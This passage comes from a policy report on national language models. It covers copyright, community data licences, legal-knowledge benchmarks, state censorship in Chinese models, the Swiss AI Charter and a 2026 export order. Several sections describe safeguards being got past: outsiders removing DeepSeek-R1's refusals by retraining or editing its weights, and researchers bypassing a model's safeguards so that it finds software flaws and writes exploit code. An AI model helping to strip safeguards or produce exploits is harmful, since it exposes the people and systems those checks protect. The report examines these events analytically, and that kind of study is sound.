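If the builder neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the base model took, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², for any base model without systemic risk. The run on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³, nearly four times that much. Whether the same work makes a builder a provider can therefore depend on what the base model's developer has disclosed.

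The AI Act gives most local projects no duties as model providers, so "compliant with the AI Act" is a weak claim for them. They need no copyright policy and no public summary of their training data. Copyright and data protection law still apply to every text they copy, but an outsider is less likely to find out what they copied.

### Whether lawful adaptation cures the base model

If a builder adapts Llama using only texts it has written permission to use, the adapted model still contains what Meta's training put into the weights. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. CENIA started LatamGPT from the same weights. Training on regional text may have overwritten some of the book, but continued pretraining is not designed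 to remove it.

Authors have sued Meta over books it downloaded from pirate libraries to train Llama. In June 2025 an American judge ruled against 13 of them because they had not presented the right evidence and arguments. He added that the ruling did not make Meta's use lawful in general.

Whether an adapter also infringes copyright depends partly on whether the weights count as a copy. Two courts gave different answers in November 2025. In a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a model that can reproduce song lyrics contains a copy of them. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. Unlike the London court, the Munich court had verbatim output as evidence. Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who copies and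 distributes weights that can reproduce a book may also be copying the book, even if the later training data was lawfully used.

Personal data raises a similar problem. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a company deploying someone else's model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The company can't check much if the developer has not disclosed the training data.

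Adapting a model with lawful data therefore doesn't change the legal status of the data its base was trained on. A builder who wants assurance about all the training data has to start from a base such as Apertus, whose data outsiders can inspect, or train from scratch. Even training from scratch doesn't fully solve the problem if the builder then tunes the model on another model's output, as BSC did for ALIA with DeepSeek-V3.

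### Communities that want control

Copyright belongs to authors and publishers. It gives a people no rights when others record their language or oral tradition, and the opt-outs described so far protect only people who run websites. Some communities have therefore written their own rules.

The best-known case is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading sentences in Māori, and some 2,500 people produced about 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition, and refused to sell them to outside companies or release them openly. Large language models raise the same questions about data, though Te Hiku did not build one.

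Te Hiku instead wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the data for the people it came from, but does not own it. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and Te Hiku judges each request by who is asking and why. It gives access to those who agree to respect Māori values, to stay within what the speakers consented to, and to pass the benefits back to Māori.

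Many Indigenous groups appeal to the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles are intended to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE gives a community or an archive a list of questions to settle before it shares anything, but it is not a licence, and nobody can sue over a breach of it.

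Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria in South Africa wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African datasets. Its Igbo name means roughly "raising up the community". People in Africa and other developing countries may use and share the data on much the same terms as under a common open licence, without the individual approval that Te Hiku requires. Users in rich countries also have to agree on a benefit for the community, in money or in another form.

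### The conflict with open release

Both licences conflict with open source as usually understood, which lets anyone use a work for any purpose. The Kaitiakitanga licence's terms depend on the purpose, and the Nwulite Obodo licence's terms depend on the user's country. If a builder trains on data under either licence and releases the weights under Apache 2.0, a company in California can download the model without agreeing to the data licence's conditions. If the builder passes those conditions on to users, the model no longer counts as open-source under the Commission's guidelines.

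The conflict most affects developers who respect a community's wishes, because they may end up with less of its language to train on than developers who ignore those wishes and use all of it. The Apertus team's rules for tuning data would exclude a dataset under either licence, because neither lets everyone use it commercially and redistribute it freely. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of web audio labelled as Māori, although Te Hiku had not given it any recordings.

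Supporters of open data argue that restrictions harm small languages. Volunteers and students do much of the work on these languages, and most will not negotiate a contract first. If large companies scrape the web anyway, a restrictive licence mainly excludes people who would have obeyed it. The Catalan government acts on this view through its Aina project, hoping that every product will support Catalan.

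Te Hiku responds that a company with thousands of processors gains far more from 300 hours of freely available recorded speech than a village does, and can then sell the resulting service back to the speakers. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, so some speakers don't accept that outsiders should now be free to profit from the language. The speakers also recorded their voices for a particular purpose, and an open licence would let others use the recordings for anything, including imitating those voices.

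The two sides partly want different things. The Catalan government mainly fears that technology will leave its language out, so giving data away makes sense. Te Hiku fears losing control over how others use its language, and an American product that handled Māori better would not address that fear.

Community control is difficult because someone has to speak for the community. A broadcaster with deep local roots, such as Te Hiku, has a good claim to do so, but speakers may disagree with it, and many live elsewhere. If Te Hiku refuses a Māori developer's request, that developer has less access to recordings of the language than under an open licence. The Nwulite Obodo licence reduces this problem for Africans by fixing the terms in advance, but nationality is a crude test that could favour a wealthy company in Johannesburg over a Yoruba teacher in London.

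### How far a licence can be enforced

A community that suspects a breach first has to prove that a developer used its data. Tests like those of Hans and colleagues can help, and so can a few invented sentences planted in the dataset, which a model is unlikely to have learned from anywhere else. Both methods are harder to use on a closed model, because outsiders often can't see the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

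The community then needs a legal right. A licence binds those who accepted it to get the data, but against someone who found a copy elsewhere, the community would have to rely on copyright. Copyright covers particular recordings and texts, and in the EU sometimes a whole database, but never the words, grammar or facts that a model learns from them. In the United States, a developer could argue that training is fair use. In the EU, a company must respect a properly expressed reservation of rights, but the directive overrides contract terms that would stop research organisations with lawful access from mining the data for science. A Kaitiakitanga clause might therefore be enforceable against a company in Berlin but not against a university there.

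Even a community that wins in court has few good remedies. A court can award money or forbid further distribution, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The only reliable way to remove a dataset from a model is to retrain the model without it. The Dutch publishers had lawyers, a contract and a cooperative developer, and they still had to accept output filters or continued payment.

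The licences are therefore strongest before anyone hands over the data. Te Hiku keeps its recordings on its own equipment, trains its own models and offers speech recognition as an online service, so users get transcriptions without receiving the data or the weights. It can also cut off a customer who breaks the terms. A community that wants to do the same has to pay for the machines and find people to run them.

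## Answers that follow local law, and who decides them

Copyright and privacy law limit what a developer may put into a model. Developers also promise answers that suit local law, which can mean that the model describes the law accurately or that its answers comply with it. In the first case, it could tell a tenant in Munich how much notice a landlord must give. In the second, it would decline to write something that is a crime to publish where the user lives. A chatbot could explain Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy correctly and then write an insult that breaks it.

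So far, the best general models have answered questions about national law more accurately than local models have. It is harder to guarantee that a model's answers comply with the law, because anyone who downloads the model can remove many of its restrictions. Unwanted restrictions can also carry over from one model to another, as Chinese political restrictions have in models that Japanese companies built on Chinese ones.

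### Tests of legal knowledge

German law students have to write long opinions that name the relevant provisions, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 81 practice cases in public law. A case cites about 4 provisions and its reference solution about 52, so the model has to work out which law applies. Three open-weight models graded each opinion against the solution, and the median grade was its score. In a separate test, the models had to recite the provisions that the solutions cite most. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

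| Model | Legal opinions | Reciting provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (best open-weight model) | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Soofi-S-Isar (German consortium) | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| SteuerLLM (adapted to German tax law) | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Soofi's builders trained it on about 27 trillion tokens, with extra German text. It recites the law better than Gemma and Qwen models of similar size but writes worse legal opinions. The German text may have taught it the wording of the statutes, but it is weak at applying them.

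No human examiner graded the opinions, and Claude ran inside agent software with its own instructions, which may have helped it. But the 23-point gap between Gemini and the best open-weight model is too large to be explained by quirks in the grading.

Results from Taiwan are more favourable to local training. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams in *TW-LegalBench*. Llama-Taiwan-70B, a Llama 3 model with further training on Taiwanese material, scored 63.4 per cent, while Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times as large, scored 60.5. They did not test the 70B Llama without the Taiwanese training, so the exact gain is unknown, but outscoring a much larger Llama model is fair evidence that the training helped. Llama-Taiwan-70B still scored lower than GPT-4o (66.2 per cent), Qwen3-235B (69.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81.0).

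All the models were bad at naming the exact provisions behind a criminal judgment. A small Taiwanese model did best, with 9.9 per cent correct, against 5.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues think the Taiwanese model had memorised court judgments. About a quarter of Claude's citations were to provisions that do not exist.

### Looking up the law instead

Laws can change after a model is trained, so Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan (2026), in *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning*, built an Uzbek legal assistant that searches the national statutes for each question and gives the model 50 passages. They tried fine-tuning the model that writes the answers but gave up. The passages total 55,000 to 90,000 tokens, which made every training run slow and expensive, and amendments would soon have made any law stored in the weights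 out of date.

The team trained the search component instead. On 504 legal questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.850 out of 1 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 0.803, both with Google's search component. Gemma's score fell to 0.724 with the team's own open search component, which clients need if their documents can't leave the building. Changing the search component lowered the score more than switching from the closed model to the open one.

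Danielyan and colleagues did not test the models without any search, but two Canadian studies suggest that this would have gone badly:

- *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on naming the right provision of Ontario's tenancy law. Training alone was not enough. Training and searching together did best, with 13 of 27 questions right, but with so few questions the lead over searching alone could be chance.
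- *GRACE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model tuned to answer legal questions with the statute in front of it. When the researchers withheld the statute, the share of its citations without support in the law rose from 19.5 to 83.2 per cent. The model had learned to quote statutes without learning what they say. Its training always supplied the text, though, so this is not a fair trial of training on the law itself.

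Searching helps less when a model must write a full legal opinion. Zubaer and colleagues tried eight search methods with seven models. The largest gain was 4.1 points, and three of the models did not clearly improve with any method. Even the best search found only 24 per cent of the provisions cited in the solutions. But when the researchers gave the models nearly all of those provisions, scores still rose by only 2.2 to 5.9 points. Gemma reached 38, half of what Claude Opus 5 scored without any statutes.

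Searching a collection of statutes is the better way to find and quote the current rule, and it works with any model, but it can't replace the ability to reason about a case. The collection also has to be complete. In the German solutions, 39 per cent of the provisions were state law, which the federal database does not contain.

### Three laws that limit answers

Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to display or spread the symbols of banned organisations, including the swastika and slogans such as "Heil Hitler". The maximum penalty is three years in prison. The law makes exceptions for art, research, teaching and reporting on history or current events. A model's answer therefore has to depend on what the user wants the slogan for, since printing it on a leaflet can be a crime even though using it in a history lesson can be legal.

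In Thailand, defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent carries three to fifteen years in prison for each count. The law lists no exceptions for teaching or reporting, and courts have rejected truth as a defence. A cautious provider therefore has a strong reason to refuse every question about the royal family, even a lawful one about the order of succession.

China regulates AI services directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the measures that took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch.

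*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the tests for Chinese models. The provider submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

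### How a limit enters a model, and whether it survives a download

A developer can build a legal limit into a model's weights or into the software that serves the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a limit in the weights is copied with them, while a limit in the serving software applies only to the provider's own service.

| Where the limit is | How it works | After someone downloads the weights |
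| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The developer leaves certain texts out | The gap remains until someone trains the model on the missing texts |
| Tuning | The developer trains the model to refuse, or to give approved answers | The habit remains, but further training or editing the weights can remove it |
| System instructions | The operator puts rules in front of every conversation | They stay behind, and the new operator writes new ones |
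| Outside filter | A separate program blocks certain requests or answers | It stays behind |

These methods suit the three laws to different degrees. If a developer removed every Nazi slogan from the training data, the model could not explain one to a pupil or recognise one in a forum post. A keyword filter would block a pupil asking about a slogan as well as someone trying to spread it. Tuning the model on examples of both kinds of use fits the German law better. For Thai law, a provider that serves many countries can add an instruction for users in Thailand alone, whereas a refusal trained into the weights would also affect a historian in Sweden.

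According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, tuned it under state rules, and filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The filters don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere, but the effects of the tuning remain. Independent groups then removed much of those effects, some by training the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions and others by editing the weights most closely linked to the refusals. Both methods largely preserved the model's other abilities.

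A German developer who releases open weights can't promise that every copy will follow German law. Whoever runs a copy as a service has to make sure it does.

### How China's rules show up in answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

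Chinese training text could explain some of this, since censors have removed so much from it. But switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one made more difference than asking in English instead of Chinese. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least dated from before the 2023 measures. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

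Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the political element by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain these differences.

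Refusals are the easiest sign of censorship to count, but counting only refusals misses much of it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright and more often left out critical facts or replaced them with official language.

The effects also reach subjects outside China. CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese official positions displaced much of the content in 24 per cent of English answers and 59 per cent of Mandarin answers. Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14 per cent in both languages, but it failed on 39 of 40 questions about Taiwan, including one about food. Another AI model, Claude, scored the answers, and the questions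 went through an intermediary service that may add instructions, so these figures may not hold for the downloaded weights.

Such failures are rare in ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A bank could accept that rate, but a newspaper or a foreign ministry would have more trouble because its questions are the ones most likely to trigger the limits.

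China's media controls also affect models that its rules don't cover, since developers everywhere collect Chinese text that includes state-controlled media. A news report by Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### Traces in models built on Chinese ones

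Qwen was the base model for 39 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Any of Qwen's political tendencies that survive further training could therefore spread to many other models.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, tested models that Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. Their later study used a Chinese list of politically sensitive questions to test Southeast Asian models derived from Qwen. The original Qwen kept closest to the official line, and the derived models varied widely.

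Such behavior can also pass from one model to another that is trained on its output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. AI Singapore distilled SEA-LION version 4.5 from a large Qwen model, so SEA-LION would be worth testing for inherited behavior of this kind.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Willison (2024) reported on a test of Qwen 2 in which some versions retrained by outsiders no longer showed the base model's refusals. In the same test, Qwen 2 refused far less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its answers were nationalist propaganda, so a low refusal count can easily mislead a builder. Anyone adapting a Chinese base model should therefore read the answers as well as count the refusals, in every language the model will serve.

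### OpenAI's localisation policy

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI set out how it would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries, in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It was already testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. For products it offers directly to the public, OpenAI makes these promises:

- If it leaves something out because of a legal requirement, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself.
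- It will also mark anything it adds.
- Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but never the substance or balance of the facts.

It also bars anyone from using its models, including those it builds with governments, for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life.

The duty to tell the user is a safeguard. A Thai student who reads that an answer omits material about the monarchy for legal reasons at least knows to look elsewhere. By contrast, in Pan and Xu's example of the Japanese scientist, the user gets a false answer and no warning.

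But the promises conflict in difficult cases. If a law bans all criticism of a king but allows praise, an answer that follows it may contain only true sentences and still change the balance of facts. OpenAI does not say which laws it would apply, or what it would do if a government also banned the notice. The promises about notices and balance cover only OpenAI's own products, so a ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models could leave the notice out.

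National developers tend to make vaguer promises. The Indian government, for example, promises systems rooted in local "regulatory frameworks". Developers who release open weights can't guarantee a notice, because someone else runs the model, but they can let outsiders inspect it. Outsiders can test the weights of Apertus without its filters or instructions and read the rules its developers used. With ChatGPT, they have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it removed.

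### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team thought that ready-made ratings of good answers would not reflect Swiss views on moral and political questions. It therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for several languages. The charter has 11 articles:

1. Response quality
2. Knowledge and reasoning standards
3. Respectful communication
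4. Preventing harm
5. Resolving value conflicts
6. Professional competence boundaries
7. Collective decision-making
8. Autonomy and personal boundaries
9. Long-term orientation and sustainability
10. Human agency
11. AI identity and limits

Each article has three to nine numbered clauses. Article 10, for example, requires that people keep the final decision and that the AI not make them dependent on it.

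The team applied the charter in the last round of training, when Qwen3-32B rated answers to controversial questions against it from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the one number Qwen would have written, the team used the probability Qwen gave to each:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

If Qwen gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the answer scored 7.4. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs. For the training itself, what mattered was how an answer ranked against ten that Apertus had written to the same question:

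reward = number of the ten that score no higher ÷ 10

An answer that matched or beat eight of the ten got a reward of 0.8, and the training made answers with high rewards more likely. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the ratings by having Qwen make a good answer worse step by step and seeing whether the scores fell. Because Qwen both wrote the bad answers and judged them, the check is weak evidence of whether Swiss people would agree with its ratings. The team's recommended system instructions for chatbots also contain a short version of the charter, but anyone who runs the model can delete it.

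To test the principles with the public, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory. Each person read all 11 articles and said how far chatbots should follow them. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3 per cent across the articles and was lowest, at 92.6 per cent, for the article barring the AI from giving licensed professional advice.

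Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. Their survey is better evidence that the values are shared than that they are distinctively Swiss, since few people anywhere would object to accuracy or courtesy and the team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland for comparison. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making, which is close to Switzerland's political tradition, among the lowest. They judged only the principles, and might have disagreed far more over what a model should say about immigration or Swiss neutrality.

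Even so, the public can read and criticize the charter, and the team plans to invite others to revise it. This is more openness than most developers offer when they say a model reflects national values.

### Who may set the limits

Critics of "cultural alignment" fear that it lets governments present censorship as respect for culture. China already describes its limits as values, and a Thai government could describe silence about the king as respect. A state that pays for a national model and puts it into schools can easily enforce such limits. The limits are also hard to detect. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal.

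Defenders of national models reply that foreign companies also impose values. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures and found refusals or omissions in all of them, mostly suited to the provider's home audience. Defenders also object that nobody elected these companies, so a Kenyan who can vote against a Kenyan government has no vote on OpenAI's rules.

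This is a good argument for Switzerland but a poor one for China, whose government has no electoral mandate either. It also matters whether people can switch chatbots. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's values can use another one, unless the state blocks the alternatives, as China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only through a clear law, for a listed purpose such as public order or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should also respect human rights wherever they operate, but the principles are not binding.

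The three laws differ in how well they meet this standard. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a German blogger convicted for posting a picture of Heinrich Himmler with a swastika. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs and says that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. Protecting the nation's image is not among the purposes the covenant lists, but China has signed the covenant without ratifying it.

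OpenAI also appeals to human rights in its rules, but it decides for itself what they require. Human rights standards don't settle most questions of culture, such as how a model should discuss abortion or address an older person. That leaves room for local choices, including ones that suit some groups in a country better than others.

The requirement of necessity is the most useful part for a builder because it rules out refusing lawful questions just to be safe. The method of Liu and colleagues could check for such refusals. A tester would ask the same lawful questions about the Thai and Swedish royal families. If the model answered only those about Sweden, it would be refusing more than the law requires.

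## Dependence on foreign suppliers and base models

A builder who adapts a foreign model depends on the company that made it and on that company's government. Open weights remove part of this dependence, because nobody abroad can switch off a copy running on a hospital's own computer. But the hospital still needs permission to use the model, people who can adapt it, a better version in a few years, and chips that probably come from an American company. In June 2026 a US government order took two leading American models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. That year Meta also kept a new model closed and Alibaba signalled that it might do the same, so builders can't count on new base models being free.

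### Six kinds of dependence

| What a builder needs | What open weights secure | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a model | A copy that nobody abroad can switch off | The strongest models are closed and available only as a service |
| The weights | Downloaded copies keep working if the developer removes the file | Someone must have kept a copy |
| A licence | Whatever the terms allow | Some developers forbid certain uses or can end the licence |
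| Future versions | The chance to go on adapting the present version | The developer may keep the next one closed |
| People who can train models | Practice in continued pretraining and tuning | Practice in training from scratch |
| Chips and cloud services | Freedom to move the model to another machine | Someone must supply the machine |

These risks take effect at different speeds. A supplier can close a service or a cloud account within minutes. If chip sales stop, the chips already delivered keep working, and the shortage grows over years. Skilled people leave more slowly still. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites DeepMind, which grew out of British research. Google bought it for about $500 million in 2014, and a steady stream of British AI specialists then moved to the United States.

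Chatham House considers foreign open models much better than foreign closed ones for countries that can't compete with the US and China, but it still sees reliance on Llama or DeepSeek as a possible problem. Most governments seem to want less than full independence. According to CNAS, they see sovereignty over models mainly as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home without relying on a foreign company's service or licence, a definition that covers only the first three rows of the table.

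### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the company received an order under US export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

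Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that open Fable sessions and requests from other companies' software ended with an error. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

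The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

American customers got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, and that the Commerce Department may reimpose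 the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

#### What holding weights would have changed

Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware could have kept working that Friday evening. Their model would also have stayed the same until they chose to change it, whereas Anthropic restored Fable with a stricter filter that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

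Open-weight models would not have helped anyone who needed Fable itself, because Anthropic has never released Fable's weights. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so most other customers could switch to one of those more easily than they could run their own. New sessions moved to models such as Opus 4.8, which was probably better for most work than anything a clinic or ministry could run on site.

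A builder who rents computers from an American cloud company could also lose access to them under a similar order, even if the model is Swiss. Having the weights lets the builder move to another provider, but only with a copy stored elsewhere and a machine ready to run it.

European politicians saw the episode as proof of dependence on foreign suppliers. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported the phrase "wake-up call" the next day. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the shutoff as adding to Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

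The episode is strong evidence that Washington can cut foreigners off without warning, but weaker evidence that it would do so to pressure an ally. The stated reason was a security flaw, the shutdown also affected Americans, and it ended within three weeks. Future orders could be more selective. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking their users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, so the government would have less reason to hesitate before issuing one.

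### Which base models national projects use

Most governments that want a national model still start with an American one. According to CNAS figures from August 2026, three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, and France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 23 projects had disclosed a base model as of January 2026. They named 36 in all, because some projects used several.

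| Base model | Developer | Times used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI (US) | 3 |
| Other | – | 1 |

Llama had 14 uses in both January and June, so it seems to have gained no new national projects in between. Its lead comes from choices builders made in earlier years. Mistral's use stopped growing sooner. The last national model based on it in the January data was Poland's PLLuM, from February 2025, although Morocco has since agreed to develop models with the company.

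Before 2025, one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used the Chinese model Qwen, and another adopted it in each quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, Chinese models were in use in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates had used Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a closed Chinese base. Kazakhstan is the most dependent of the six because only 01.AI could supply a successor to that unpublished base, while the other countries can download Qwen and work on it on their own.

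CNAS says that about 40 per cent of all model projects now train from scratch, though the share is about a third by the index's own counts. According to CNAS, governments do this because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers. These models are far from the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion.

The index counts projects rather than users, so a ministry's pilot carries the same weight as a model that millions of people use. It also has no data on base models that projects keep secret.

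### What the licence allows

Models that are equally easy to download can give their users very different rights. The table compares the Llama 3.1 licence with Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for Qwen3. Llama 3.1 is the base of LatamGPT and of one SEA-LION version 3 model.

| | Llama 3.1 licence | Apache 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model | The copyright licence is irrevocable |
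| Forbidden uses | A list that Meta wrote | None |
| Very large companies | Need Meta's permission if they had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | No limit |
| Name of an adapted model | Must begin with "Llama" | Free choice |
| Notices | Must display "Built with Llama" and include the licence | Must include the licence and mark changed files |
| Disputes | Californian law and courts | The licence names none |

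The uses forbidden by Llama's license include military uses and espionage, so a country that builds its national model on Llama needs Meta's consent before its own army may use the model. Meta has given that consent to the US government and a number of its allies. The license's limit of 700 million users matters much less to a national project, since few countries have that many people.

The Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama, or trained on its output, to begin the model's name with "Llama". This is a small irritation for a government that wants a national symbol. AI Singapore's model based on Llama 3.1, for example, is called Llama-SEA-LION.

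A model's developer can also change the licence terms from one version to the next. Llama 4's use policy withholds the licence from people and companies based in the European Union, because the models process images as well as text. An EU project that had built on Llama 3.1 could keep its model but couldn't upgrade to Llama 4. Alibaba loosened its terms instead. It had required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission to use its largest Qwen2.5 model, but it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. In licensing, a Chinese base model currently gives builders more freedom than the most popular American one.

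Adapted models usually keep the licence of their base model, so everyone who downloads one also accepts the foreign developer's terms. Developers who train a model from scratch can choose its licence. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, but the documentation for another Korean model, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B*, lists Upstage's own licence. A domestic model can therefore come with more conditions than a foreign one.

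These limits are all legal, not technical. Meta can't remotely delete Llama from a ministry's computers. It would have to find out about a breach, end the licence and sue. A government might risk that in an emergency, but a bank or a hospital would probably stop using the model.

### If suppliers stop releasing weights

Developers who build on an open-weight model have no guarantee that its supplier will release the next version openly. In 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's new model, Muse Spark, was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Meta's internal review had put the model's chemical and biological capabilities in the "high risk" category before safeguards. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez concludes that many national projects will have to find another base model if Meta continues this way, and adds that Alibaba is also signalling a more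 closed approach.

If a supplier stopped releasing open-weight models, the existing ones would still work. A builder could keep adapting Llama 3.1 for years, and its Basque or Quechua would not get worse. But the model would fall further behind, as LatamGPT already has behind newer and smaller models. The builder could switch to a different model family, as AI Singapore has done, but would have to check the new tokenizer, repeat the training and tests, and accept a new licence.

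#### China's draft export controls

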